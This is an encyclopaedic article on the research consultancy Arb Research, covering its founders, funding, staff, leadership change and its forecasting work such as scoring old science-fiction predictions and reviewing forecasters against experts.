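# Arb Research: founding, founders and organizational history

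## What Arb Research is and how it was founded

Arb Research, often called Arb, is a small research consultancy that Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech founded in 2021. Clients pay the firm to answer questions about artificial intelligence (AI), forecasting, pandemics and how science works. Yagudin had a background in competitive forecasting. Leech was partway through a doctorate in AI at the University of Bristol and had been modelling Covid since 2020.

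Nearly everything on record about the firm's beginnings comes from its two founders. *Arb*, a short encyclopaedia entry on the EA Forum, gives the founding year and both founders' names, but its last edit, in October 2022, came from Leech's own user account, so it is not independent confirmation. The forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out, using evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and time. Its donors fund work on global health, animal welfare, and reducing the risks from pandemics and advanced AI. Many of Arb's early clients and readers came from the movement.

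### What a research consultancy does

The EA Forum's *Consultancy* defines a consultancy as an organization that sells specialist advice. A research consultancy sells answers to questions set by its clients, and those answers may be published or kept private.

The arrangement suits clients with real but short-term needs. Muehlhauser (2021), in *EA needs consultancies*, described the problem from inside Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to the effective altruism movement. Muehlhauser often wanted a strong analyst for two months, but could not hire anyone that good for so short a time, and sifting hundreds of applicants for so little work would not have been worthwhile. A consultancy can employ that analyst permanently, because demand is steadier across many clients than at any one of them. Muehlhauser guessed that Open Philanthropy alone would want more analysis than the movement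 could supply, even if Rethink Priorities, an existing consultancy of this type, grew as fast as it could and several imitators joined it. The June 2021 post urged more people to start such firms. It is unknown whether the post prompted Yagudin and Leech, but within months they set up something close to what Muehlhauser had asked for.

Related kinds of organisation differ mainly in who chooses the question. A think tank usually sets its own agenda and publishes to influence policy. Staff at a grant-funded institute also choose their questions, within a programme that a funder has agreed to support. A forecasting platform is a website where many people enter probabilities for the same events. Its operators score and combine the entries, and no one has to write a report. These categories overlap in practice. Muehlhauser counted the think tank RAND among consultancies because it works at clients'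 request, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, advertised for a head of consulting services in September 2025.

Most of Arb's work fits the definition, but some does not. The firm takes grants as well as fees, and it pays for some studies itself. On a March 2026 copy of its news page, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research Work Portfolio*, the client for a paper on AI test scores is listed as "Pro bono". No outside client commissioned that paper, so Arb was acting like an institute. On the same page, Arb described most of its 2025 work as private, which would be unusual for a think tank that depends on its publications. Arb's work with Metaculus shows more clearly how it differs from a platform. Arb wrote research questions about the future of AI, and Metaculus built a forecasting series on them in March 2024.

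Muehlhauser acknowledged the model's weaknesses. Consultancies can charge a lot for generic advice and polished slides, or give cover for a decision a manager has already made. Even careful work can fail, because outsiders lack the background that full-time employees pick up, and small misjudgements can make a report useless to the client. Only Arb's clients can tell how often its private work has had either problem.

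### Misha Yagudin and Samotsvety

Yagudin is publicly known for Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Yagudin started with Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland, according to EA Forum's *Samotsvety Forecasting*. Its members practise judgmental forecasting, which means using human judgment, rather than a statistical model alone, to estimate the probability of future events. They have estimated the risk of a nuclear strike on London and bet correctly that Russia would invade Ukraine.

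Forecasters measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If someone gives an 80% chance that a law will pass and a 30% chance that a strike will go ahead, and both happen, the squared gaps are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, for a Brier score of 0.265. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. Researchers use the score outside tournaments too. Lu (2025) applied it to AI models on 464 Metaculus questions in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*.

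Yagudin scored 0.185 on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, against a median of 0.275, according to the track record that Samotsvety publishes. Lower scores are better. On a yes-or-no question, the site adds the squared error for "yes" to the squared error for "no", which doubles the score, so always forecasting 50% earns 0.5. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, Yagudin's score would be equivalent to being off by about 30 percentage points on every question, and the median to being off by about 37. That is a clear advantage, though one of that size shows only over many questions.

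Samotsvety entered CSET-Foretell, a tournament later renamed INFER, as a team of three. Foretell ranked teams by relative Brier score, which adds up the differences between a forecaster's scores and those of other participants on the same questions, so a negative number means better than the crowd. Samotsvety won the 2020 season with −0.912, against −0.062 for the second team. It won again in 2021 with −3.259, against −0.889 for the second team and −0.267 for a group of "Pro Forecasters". Yagudin finished seventh individually in the first season and third in the second.

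The team placed first in 2021 in both versions of the figures, so its rank is safer to rely on than the ratio between its score and the next best. An older copy of the Samotsvety page gives the 2021 scores as −2.43 and −1.039, and says the team was a bit more than twice as good as the next best. By the later figures, it would be more than three and a half times as good. By the 2020 figures, it would be nearly fifteen times as good, mostly because the runners-up that year had barely beaten the crowd. The team gave no reason for revising the 2021 numbers, but questions that resolved late may explain the change.

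The leaderboards require a login, but outsiders have looked at them. Samotsvety's *Media mentions* quotes a Vox profile, which found that the four most accurate forecasters in INFER's history all belonged to the group and that the gap between them and fifth place was wider than the gap between fifth and tenth. Jason Matheny, then head of RAND, which ran INFER, told Vox he admired the group's accuracy and its habit of scoring itself. The German magazine Spektrum counted 15 members worldwide, all working from public information. The group chose these extracts, and they are flattering, but the Vox finding is still a check on the central claim by someone with no stake in it.

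Several members also hold the title of superforecaster. The word generally means someone with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, but it is also a trademark of the company Good Judgment, which awards the title to forecasters it selects. Yagudin's entry on the team's page does not list the title.

None of this is a record of Arb's own work. Tournaments test whether people can make good numerical estimates on well-defined questions, while literature reviews and grant assessments require other skills too. Still, the tournament record gave the new firm a credential that strangers could check, in a field where, as Muehlhauser noted, clients have little time for anyone unproven.

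Yagudin's other venture from these years is Quantified Intuitions, an educational project. In a biography for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Yagudin claims to have co-founded Quantified Intuitions and to advise it. Yagudin calls it a research non-profit focused on epistemics, or how people form and test their beliefs.

### Gavin Leech

Leech's *academic cv* lists a degree in economics and philosophy from Aberdeen, another in mathematics and statistics from the Open University, and three years as a data scientist at the insurer AXA, building models to price policies and assess medical risk. Leech's doctorate in AI at Bristol ran from 2020 to 2024. *Gavin Leech*, a biography published by the research non-profit Foresight Institute, gives the doctorate's "actual topics" as epidemiology, metascience and machine learning.

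In 2020 Leech began working with EpidemicForecasting.org, a group that modelled Covid, and contributed to a paper in *Science* on the effect of government measures. Leech then led a study of mass mask-wearing from data collection to acceptance by the journal *PNAS*. The study concluded that mass mask-wearing reduces transmission. In September 2021, around the time Arb was starting, Leech briefed the British Cabinet Office's Covid task force.

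Metascience is the study of how research is done and where it goes wrong. Leech's best-known contribution is *Reversals in Psychology*, a collection of findings that failed when other researchers repeated the experiments. Its 2021 version appeared on a blog run by the publisher of *Nature*. Arb has also checked other people's claims throughout its later public work. Leech has kept a personal blog since 2010, with more than 140 posts, and has written about 1,200 book reviews.

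Leech claims to forecast at a level "above superforecaster" but gives no score. Public numbers support Yagudin's results, so the firm's forecasting credentials at the start were mainly Yagudin's.

Both founders had close ties to people who might hire them. Leech's forum profile, under the name Gavin, lists conflicts of interest that include Open Philanthropy, the movement's Infrastructure Fund and Emergent Ventures, a programme that gave Leech a career grant in 2021. From 2018 to 2022, Leech also vetted applicants for AI Safety Camp, a training programme for new researchers that Arb later evaluated. Leech published these overlaps, which are hard to avoid in a small field.

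### The first months

The month Arb Research was founded is not documented, but the evidence best fits a start in the second half of 2021, probably late in it. Leech's CV dates the firm to 2021, yet Leech's *Favourite things of 2022* lists "Started my first company, Arb" among that year's work. The founders may have taken contracts before they set up a company, which would explain both dates, though Leech does not say so. By Leech's count, they had won three big contracts and finished four subprojects by about the turn of the year. In a hiring notice posted between May and September 2022, the founders looked back on their "first 6 months".

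The original legal form is just as unclear. CorpSignals' *Arb Research Ltd* (2026) records a private company of that name, registered on 6 March 2026 at a London address shared by more than 110,000 companies. The listing names neither the owner nor the directors, so the company may be the consultancy under a new legal form or an unrelated business. Either way, the listing doesn't show what legal form the founders used in 2021.

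In its hiring notice, the fullest early account of its work, Arb said it had worked on forecasting, vaccine strategy, AI risk, economics, cause prioritisation (comparing problems such as malaria and nuclear war as uses of charitable money), grantmaking and large-scale data collection. It was also helping Emergent Ventures and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, with a programme for AI talent. This is a wide range for two founders in half a year, and it suggests that they took whatever work clients offered. They partly acknowledged this, writing "Consulting is reactive", but added that they had plenty of their own ideas, which a recruit could help shape. They wanted researchers with a background in machine learning, forecasting, technical writing, blogging "or some other hard thing".

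The firm's forum profile has a shorter and more opinionated list of specialties: AI, forecasting, pandemics, metascience and "jaundiced literature reviews". The first three are also in the notice. The profile drops economics, cause prioritisation and grantmaking, and adds metascience and sceptical reading, both long-standing interests of Leech's. It is closer to an advertisement for the work the founders hoped to get, while the notice lists what clients had already bought.

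The firm posted several of its own ideas on the forum, none of them set by a client. One was a public database of base rates, meaning how often a given kind of event happens, which forecasters use as a starting point before they look at the details of a case. Another was to have language models check citations. Checking whether a cited article makes the claim at all seemed feasible with the technology of the time, but judging whether the article is strong evidence for the claim seemed very hard, mostly because nobody had a set of correct answers to test against. A third was to evaluate very large foundations the way charity evaluators assess individual charities. Arb reasoned that persuading a few people at a foundation could redirect enormous sums.

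The closest thing to a formal mission statement in Arb's early descriptions of itself is a line in the hiring notice: "We only take work we think is important." The founders did not define "important" there or give an example of a job they had turned down. The subjects they listed are mostly ones that effective altruists would consider priorities, so the rule was probably sincere. But it may also have led them to turn down little work while most potential clients shared their view of what mattered.

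## Staff, clients and ways of working

Arb's control over a piece of work depends on who pays for it. A client who pays a fee sets the question and usually decides whether anyone else sees the answer. For grant-funded work, Arb proposes the question, but a funder has to like it. When Arb spends its own money, it can study and publish what it wants until that money runs out.

### Fees, grants and the firm's own money

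In 2022, Arb helped with an AI talent programme as work for clients. That April, Marginal Revolution's *AI for Emergent Ventures* (2022) announced that Emergent Ventures had received a gift from Schmidt Futures to find and support AI researchers in emerging economies. The organisers believed that credential requirements, slow reviews and ageism kept talented people from seeking support. They offered a very short application form, a quick answer and no deadline. Arb's hiring notice in *Who's hiring?* (2022) mentions the work, but there is no record of exactly what Arb did. The clients had already set the aim, and any report went to them.

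Arb has published some of its paid work, including an assessment of AI Safety Camp that it posted on the EA Forum. The camp's organisers paid Arb $10,000 for the assessment, according to Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research*, a largely machine-written profile of the firm.

Arb's best-documented grant came from Lightspeed Grants in 2023. *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)* invited requests for $5,000 to $5 million on a minimal form. A table from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which ran its own round at the same time, lists Arb's award as $133,900, all from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The first instalment was $92,900, which leaves $41,000 for the second. If a researcher cost $100,000 a year, the whole sum would pay for about sixteen months of one person's work.

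The purpose of the money is less clear, because the table lists it only as "TBD". Longterm Wiki's profile mentions an undated "generous open-ended grant" from Lightspeed for AI and forecasting projects, which may be the same award. An open-ended grant lets Arb choose its own questions. Other grants have been narrower. For example, Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — Shallow Review of AI Safety Research* records that Open Philanthropy gave $5,000 in November 2024 to update a survey Arb had already published once.

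At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each member of a panel states how valuable more money would be to each applicant, and an algorithm lets the members take turns at handing out funds. This method favours projects that excite at least one member over projects that everyone mildly likes, which helps explain why a grant can suit unusual research. Lightspeed used a separate panel, though apparently a similar method. Consulting work, by contrast, requires a client with a problem to solve.

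Arb's clearest example of self-funded work is its February 2026 paper on AI test scores, which it marked "Pro bono". The researchers chose the question and released both the paper and the code. They called it the first entry in a larger research programme and warned that the rest would take far more work. Longterm Wiki's profile also mentions self-funded research on "hidden interpolation" in leading AI models, which sounds like part of the same programme.

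### How one project ran

Arb's list of the scientific breakthroughs of 2025 doesn't fit any single payment model, and its working methods are the easiest to follow of any Arb project. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Frontier of the Year 2025* (2025), it began with Leech's frustration at science journalism. Articles often lacked a link to the original study, left out how much better a new treatment was than the last, and presented speculative results as solid. Leech first tried to do better alone. In 2025 Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that designs and runs philanthropic funds, supported a more systematic attempt.

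Arb had proposed a similar idea earlier on its forum account, where it suggested collecting "more general breakthroughs", from broken engineering records to new art styles, as evidence on questions such as whether ideas are getting harder to find. Renaissance Philanthropy is listed among Arb's clients, but in this case it backed work on a question that Arb already wanted to answer, and the result is public.

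Leech made the list with Lauren Gilbert, a physicist turned development economist, and Ulkar Aghayeva, a former laboratory biologist who now writes about science. Fellows from the Big If True programme helped with fields the three knew less well. A developer built the website, and 21 other people, including Yagudin, commented.

The team collected 202 results and made two main judgments about each: how likely it was to generalise, or hold up beyond the original study, and how much it would change the world if it did. A drug that has cured only mice, for example, might rate low on the first and high on the second. The team called these judgments "avowedly subjective" and asked readers to email corrections. It also deliberately favoured results that lay readers could understand and that might soon be useful. The list is therefore useful to a philanthropist looking for projects, but it is a poor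 measure of how much progress each science made.

Other projects have involved many more people for a shorter time. In late November 2025, Arb joined Poseidon Research and the NYC Impact Hub to try to read every paper at that year's NeurIPS, a large AI conference, over one long weekend. According to Poseidon Research's *Gradient Descent into Madness* (2025), volunteers received papers at random, had 15 minutes for each, and entered notes in a shared database, with help from a language model if they liked. The event page lists 58 attendees. At that pace, someone who read for all thirty scheduled hours would have finished about 120 papers, so the notes could only serve as an initial sorting of the papers.

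### Who does the work

The size of Arb's staff is hard to track because its bylines and notices rarely separate employees from contractors. Arb began with its two founders, who took applications by email. In a notice written after the firm's second year, Leech said the staff included a philosophy PhD, two college dropouts, a superforecaster and a machine learning PhD. That makes at least five people if nobody fits two of the descriptions. Leech gave no names, but may be the machine learning PhD.

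Sam Holton is the clearest example of a non-founder doing Arb's work. Holton posted the AI Safety Camp assessment in January 2024 with Arb's name in the title, and Leech explained in replies to readers how Holton had produced the main estimates. It is unclear whether Holton was an employee or a contractor.

It is less clear whether David Mathers worked for Arb. The EA Forum page about Arb links to four posts by Mathers from October 2022 to June 2023. Two are about a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom on sharing the world with digital minds, one is a warning against popular discussions of AI "sentience", and one is about whether governments would want to settle other star systems. Mathers could be the philosopher on Leech's list. But the same page links to a post by Holden Karnofsky, who was a client, and to two by Jan Kulveit, who helped lead a separate research group in Prague. A link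 there therefore shows a connection with Arb's work, but not necessarily employment.

By 2025 the group was much larger. Arb's review of that year, in Longterm Wiki's copy of its news page, lists 27 first names in the byline. The firm counted its staff that year as 4.8 full-time equivalents. If that figure included all 27 people and they worked equal amounts, each would have done about nine weeks of full-time work. More likely, a few people worked most of the year and the rest joined for single projects. The byline includes a Lauren and an Ulkar, who seem to be Gilbert and Aghayeva, credited for their work on the breakthroughs list. It also includes a Sam and a David, who may be Holton and Mathers, but we can't confirm this from first names alone.

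All seven people in the February 2026 paper's byline also appear in the 2025 byline, so at least some of the wider group stayed on. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who wrote the firm's best-known book with Leech, is not in the 2025 byline, which suggests that Patel was a co-author and not a member of staff. The 2025 *PNAS* paper on AI bias against human writing was also a collaboration, with Kulveit's group in Prague.

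### Remote work, pay and the 2025 figures

Arb hires people to work remotely, in any time zone, and in its later notice it promised a "US wage" without giving an amount. The offer would have appealed to researchers in much of Europe, where similar jobs usually pay less, but it also raised what Arb had to earn from each project.

The firm makes up for the distance by bringing staff together for long stretches. They spent half of 2022 together, and the notice described later retreats as optional. In 2025 they spent three months together in Stockholm and London.

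Arb completed 37 projects in 2025 with 4.8 full-time posts, or about one project for every seven weeks of a person's time. The typical project was probably shorter, because a few large ones, such as the survey of AI safety research, would have taken up much of the year. The total shows that Arb takes many small jobs, but it isn't a reliable measure for comparing Arb's productivity with that of other organizations, because Arb did not define a project and a two-day review may count the same as a two-month study.

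Arb described most of its 2025 work as "again private", which implies that most of its 2024 work was private too. It gave no percentage. Its publications therefore cover less than half of its work in those years, and they are not a random sample, because public projects are more likely to have been funded by grants, by the firm itself, or by clients who wanted publicity.

### Clients and commissions

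A copy of Arb's homepage from 20 March 2026, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research*, lists eight clients. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy give money away. The Institute for Progress, the Mercatus Center and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) work on public policy. FAR AI researches AI safety, and Stripe is a payments company whose publishing arm, Stripe Press, published Patel and Leech's book on AI.

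The client list is presumably incomplete, since the homepage introduces it with the word "include". Arb's early clients came from effective altruist circles, but several of these organisations are outside the movement. The list names no leading AI developer, which matters because Arb now checks the tests those companies use, though a private client could be missing.

The past work described on Arb's homepage is more varied than its client list. Arb has looked for places to hold clinical trials and reviewed both the economics of elite education and progress in generative biology (the use of AI to design proteins and other biological molecules). The homepage links to reports on all three but does not identify the client for each. The two biological projects probably date from after the firm's second year, when Leech wrote that it had lately been on a "biotech jaunt". Emergent Ventures gave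 Arb a small grant for work on the automatic approval of medicines in Britain, according to Longterm Wiki's profile.

The homepage lists a narrower plan for 2026, which is to build AI tools and investigate unscientific practices in AI testing. The same profile describes an earlier project on machine unlearning (removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model) as a test of whether Arb could do machine learning consulting. Arb seems to have been preparing to sell technical work alongside literature reviews.

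### From Yagudin and Leech to Leech and Dillon

The homepage copy also shows a change in leadership. In its 2022 notice and the later one, Arb said that Yagudin and Leech led the firm. By 20 March 2026, the names at the foot of the homepage were Gavin Leech and Charles Dillon.

The change probably came in the first months of 2026. The byline of the December 2025 review has 27 names, with Misha second and no Charles. One version of Dillon's forum biography doesn't mention Arb, although the posts beneath it include an analysis of AI models released in February 2026. Another version, with a newer post at the top, reads "Partner @Arb Research". People often update such biographies late, so the homepage is the better guide to the date.

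Neither founder seems to have explained the change publicly. Yagudin may have left, taken a smaller role, or stayed on as an owner no longer named on the homepage. The London company Arb Research Ltd dates from two weeks before the homepage copy, so if it is the same firm, the new leadership and the new company could be part of the same reorganisation.

Dillon had been a quantitative trader in London and had done forecasting research as a volunteer for Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities' *Charles Dillon* lists two studies of Metaculus, one on how its users' predictions about AI had turned out and one on how the number of forecasts on a question affects their quality. Yagudin is publicly known for forecasting in competitions, while Dillon's published work is closer to what Arb had done for clients, which was reviewing and scoring other people's forecasts.

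## Forecasting work: comparing forecasters and scoring old predictions

Forecasting work can mean making forecasts, testing how good forecasters are by checking old predictions against what happened, or choosing questions for others to forecast. Choosing questions takes a sense of what would be useful to know but doesn't require stating probabilities. Samotsvety's members make forecasts, such as the probability of an invasion. Arb's best-known early projects, both from 2022, tested other people's predictions. Because Yagudin belongs to both groups, Samotsvety's forecasts can easily be credited to Arb by mistake.

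### Do amateurs beat intelligence analysts?

In 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported a leaked result from a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. The best amateurs, using public information, had supposedly beaten analysts with access to classified information by about 30%. Many people later cited the figure as proof that superforecasters outperform experts.

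Open Philanthropy funded Arb to review the research on forecasters and experts. In March 2022 Yagudin and a co-author posting as "technicalities" published the review on the EA Forum as *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*. The review took 2.1 person-weeks. The authors were 99% confident that forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple statistical models. They were much less sure that forecasters beat experts, because few studies had made the comparison. Some of those studies used experts who had goals besides accuracy, and others had too few experts to produce a good combined forecast.

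The 30% figure seemed to rest on an unpublished 2015 paper by Goldstein and colleagues. The paper compared forecasts on 139 questions from an internal prediction market for intelligence analysts and from the Good Judgment Project, an academic team in the tournament. The analysts' market had an error score of 0.23, and the project's best method scored 0.15, about 35% lower.

The two sides combined their forecasts differently, which complicates the comparison. In a prediction market, people trade bets and the price serves as the forecast, which works poorly when few people trade. The project's best method took recent forecasts from selected people, gave more weight to people with better records, and then pushed the combined figure towards 0% or 100%. That last step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If several people each say 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence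 supports a higher figure. One common rule doubles the log-odds, which turns 70% into about 84%.

The 35% gap therefore reflects both the forecasters' skill and how well their forecasts were combined. The project also ran a prediction market for its amateurs, which allows a fairer comparison, and it did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the amateurs' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Goldstein and colleagues picked the winning method after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

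Christian Ruhl, a reader who knew the tournament in detail, raised another problem. Analysts chose which questions to answer, so a specialist in the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. If so, the study didn't test experts in their own fields. Leech agreed that the study was weak evidence either way, and said the aim was to stop people treating it as strong evidence for forecasters.

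The best evidence came from infectious disease. One study found that forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. An unpublished extension, the only work to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, found an advantage of about 3% for the forecasters. For AI, the authors gave a 40% chance that recruiting machine learning professionals who enjoy forecasting might be better than relying on generalists.

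In the review's first version, Arb wrongly said that superforecasters had outperformed the intelligence community. A reader, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Yagudin at first defended the wording, citing a 2017 article by the project's researchers. Arb then emailed Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, and changed the text after the company confirmed that the study had no pool made up only of superforecasters. In a later forum post, Good Judgment called the review "thoughtful" and admitted that imprecise language on its own website had added to the confusion.

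### The version for policymakers

A year later Leech and Yagudin rewrote the work for a wider audience in *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), published by the Institute for Progress. The article reported that the amateurs' advantage in the fairer comparison was 10%, which was not statistically significant. It also described a 217-question project by the forecasting company Hypermind, apparently the same disease research. Experienced forecasters were 3% more accurate than the average expert, and experts with forecasting experience did best. The experts had all volunteered to forecast, so the result may understate the gap between forecasters and experts in general.

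The article is more favourable to forecasters than the review. It says there is "good reason to suspect" that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probabilistic forecasting. A non-significant 10% difference and a 3% difference don't support a claim that strong, though elsewhere the article calls the advantage small. It also repeats a well-known finding from Philip Tetlock's 2005 book that experts did no better than "dilettantes". It leaves out Leech's April 2022 point that these dilettantes were mostly misunderstood, and were experts with doctorates forecasting outside their precise area.

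Its practical advice depends less on which group forecasts better. Leech and Yagudin told officials to put probabilities in memos, keep track records and poll colleagues anonymously. They also suggested hiring top outside forecasters, which "could pay off enormously". Both had an interest in that market, which a note at the foot of the article disclosed. The article also included evidence against outside forecasters, noting that US intelligence was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from early December 2021, while Metaculus users did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February.

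### Scoring Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Tournament questions usually resolve within months, but Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know about predictions made decades ahead. He had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history, and a common reply was that people are hopeless at predicting the distant future. To test that reply, he asked Arb to score predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. He discussed the results in June 2022 in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

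Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for entertaining fiction, not for being right. Picking people known for successful predictions would have biased the result in their favor. His choice doesn't entirely remove that bias, since a writer whose imagined future soon looked silly may have been less likely to become a classic.

Arb finished the job in about eight weeks. Its researchers first gathered 475 digital files of essays, books and interviews, leaving out fiction. The files covered about 33% of the three authors' nonfiction. The researchers then extracted predictions by using pattern-matching to search for telltale wording and by reading the text themselves, and dropped any predictions unrelated to technology.

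Arb and its contractors recorded four things about each prediction:

- **How far ahead it looked.** Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled in the average for that author's dated ones.
- **Whether it came true.** A prediction scored 2 if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong.
- **What it was about.** Some predictions concerned only what technology could do, while others concerned its effects on the economy or culture.
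- **How difficult it was.** A 1 was already generally known, a 2 was expert consensus, a 3 was speculative but on trend, a 4 was above trend or oddly detailed, and a 5 was "prescient, no trend to go off".

In 1964, for example, Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would use a phone's screen to study documents and read passages from books, as well as to see the person they were calling. Smartphones had made this true by 2014, so the prediction scores 2. It has a definite date, 50 years ahead, and is about what technology can do. Arb rated its difficulty at 4 or above. The prediction therefore counts as a success in all four columns below.

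The table shows correct and incorrect predictions made at least 30 years ahead, with the percentage correct in brackets. The percentages exclude ambiguous predictions and near misses.

| Author | All | Technology only | Difficulty 4 or 5 | Difficult, technology only and dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 right, 29 wrong (44%) | 11 right, 4 wrong (73%) | 10 right, 11 wrong (48%) | 5 right, 1 wrong (83%) |
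| Clarke | 129 right, 148 wrong (47%) | 85 right, 82 wrong (51%) | 14 right, 10 wrong (58%) | 6 right, 5 wrong (55%) |
| Heinlein | 19 right, 41 wrong (32%) | 14 right, 20 wrong (41%) | 1 right, 16 wrong (6%) | 0 right, 1 wrong (0%) |

All three writers were better at predicting technology than its effects on the economy and culture. Without the technology predictions, Asimov's success rate falls to 32%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 19%.

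The difficulty ratings are harder to trust. Asimov and Clarke did slightly better on difficult predictions than on easy ones, the reverse of what a good difficulty scale should produce. The numbers are small, so this could be chance. But hindsight may also have biased the ratings, because the scorers knew how the future had turned out and the top rating was "prescient", a word people normally use for predictions that came true.

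### Karnofsky's reading and Luu's objection

Karnofsky found Asimov impressive, Clarke solid but harder to judge, and Heinlein bad. Heinlein had predicted a lot of outlandish space travel, and some of his correct predictions were obvious, such as that there would still be no time travel. Karnofsky thought the three were "mediocre" at worst overall, even though they had apparently made their predictions off the cuff. He expected modern forecasts about AI to be at least as good, because they draw on surveys of researchers, thousands of hours of analysis and training in probability.

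Karnofsky admitted that there was no clear standard for a good score. Getting half of the predictions right is impressive if they were bold and detailed, but not if they were as easy as calling coin flips, so judging the score requires reading them. Karnofsky also didn't ask Arb to measure how confident the writers had been. The study can therefore show that they were often right, but not whether their confidence matched their accuracy.

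That September, Linch (2022) shared an essay on the EA Forum by the programmer Dan Luu, who reached a much worse verdict on futurists. Luu scored people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found 7% accuracy for Ray Kurzweil, 3% for Michio Kaku and 10% for Patrick Dixon. Luu found more accurate predictors outside that list, and most of them had deep knowledge of their subject and learned from their mistakes.

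Luu also objected to how Arb and Karnofsky had counted. Karnofsky left near misses out of his percentages, while Luu considered them misses. Arb had marked as right some statements that Luu wouldn't have scored at all, such as claims that something "may well" happen or that an existing trend would continue. Most of the predictions were vague, so their success rate is weak evidence of how often a precise, dated forecast about AI will come true.

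Arb put near misses and ambiguous predictions in one category, so an exact recount by Luu's standard isn't possible from the published totals. Counting the whole category as wrong while keeping Arb's other judgments gives minimum scores of 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. These are clearly worse than the "about half" Karnofsky reported for Asimov and Clarke, but still several times higher than Luu's scores for the futurists on Wikipedia's list. Luu accepted that the three writers came out ahead even on a stricter count. The complaint about vagueness is more serious because a recount can't resolve it.

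One reply to Luu was that strict scoring treats a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. Zach Stein-Perlman, who said he hadn't read the essay, argued on the forum that old futurists' failures should barely affect anyone's view of a careful modern analysis, which readers can judge on its merits. That is reasonable, but it also weakens Karnofsky's case, because old futurists' successes would then be weak evidence about modern forecasts too.

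### Automating the method

Scoring more people this way would be expensive, so Jonny Spicer of Sage, a forecasting organisation, tried to use language models for part of the work. In *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?*, posted in January, Spicer (2025) asked EA Forum readers to suggest other people to score.

Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes the trial, which covered a single article Asimov wrote for the *Toronto Star*. OpenAI's GPT-4o was too erratic, finding between 6 and 17 predictions in the same text. OpenAI's o1 was steadier, finding 12 to 17. In the run Spicer reported, o1 found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb. It missed two predictions about fertility and two about space, possibly because it classed the fertility predictions as unrelated to technology and merged the space predictions with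 similar ones.

For half of Arb's entries, the model both found the prediction and agreed with Arb's score. That figure may overstate its performance, because Spicer had adjusted the instructions to bring the model's generally harsher scores closer to Arb's. But if Luu was right that Arb scored too generously, harsher scores might have been more accurate, even though they agreed less with Arb's. Spicer didn't try to automate the difficulty ratings or the collection of sources, which had taken Arb five person-weeks. Newer models would probably find more of the predictions, but they would still need a rule for scoring vague ones.

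### Questions for Metaculus

Arb also chose questions for other people to forecast. Open Philanthropy commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a long list meant to help it build more accurate models of AI progress. Some were ordinary forecasting questions, some could never be settled, and others were closer to research projects. Arb sorted the most important ones by what a funder could do with them, such as putting them in a tournament, paying for rough estimates or gathering data.

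One question was what share of labour AI would automate by various dates. Arb defined this by how many fewer hours people would need in a later year to produce the same things they produced in 2023. No official statistic measures this, so Arb proposed a "resolution council", a panel that would make a best estimate when a question came due.

christian (2024), in *Announcing the Future of AI Question Series*, introduced the Metaculus version on 13 March 2024. Metaculus thanked Leech, Yagudin, Sempere and David Mathers for identifying the questions, which is good evidence that Mathers worked on at least one Arb project. Will Aldred of Metaculus turned a subset of the list into questions for the site, on subjects including frontier models, safety teams at AI companies and the EU's AI Act. Metaculus lists 20 questions in the series, and Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024) gives an end date in January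 2048. Arb had suggested a different site, Manifold, if Open Philanthropy could use only one, because an earlier AI tournament on Metaculus had met with limited success.

### Paying for corrections

Arb published its scores for the three writers prediction by prediction and offered $5 for each spreadsheet cell it changed in response to a reader's criticism. It also promised to list every criticism publicly, including those it rejected. One reader objected that Arb had marked Heinlein right for predicting that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb's data collector agreed, changed the rating to "ambiguous" and offered the reader $10, though the reader still considered the prediction a plain miss. When another reader questioned a prediction by Asimov about cities in space, Arb found that it had misread the date and withdrew the score.

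Luu disagreed with many of the scores but considered the payments and Arb's own checks a sensible way to deal with unreliable scorers. These measures work best on isolated mistakes. Moving one of Heinlein's 19 correct predictions to "ambiguous" lowers his success rate by about one percentage point, while counting ambiguous predictions and near misses as wrong lowers Asimov's by nine points. The bounty didn't cover the choice of how to count those predictions because it isn't recorded in any cell of the spreadsheet, but any reader can recalculate the rate from the published totals.

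## AI safety work: programme evaluation, field reviews and checks on AI tests

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Arb has evaluated a training programme in this field, reviewed the field's research, and checked whether AI tests measure what they are meant to. Each job needs different evidence. To evaluate a programme, Arb must estimate what its participants would have done without it. A review needs to be complete and accurate, and researchers can check an AI test by experiment.

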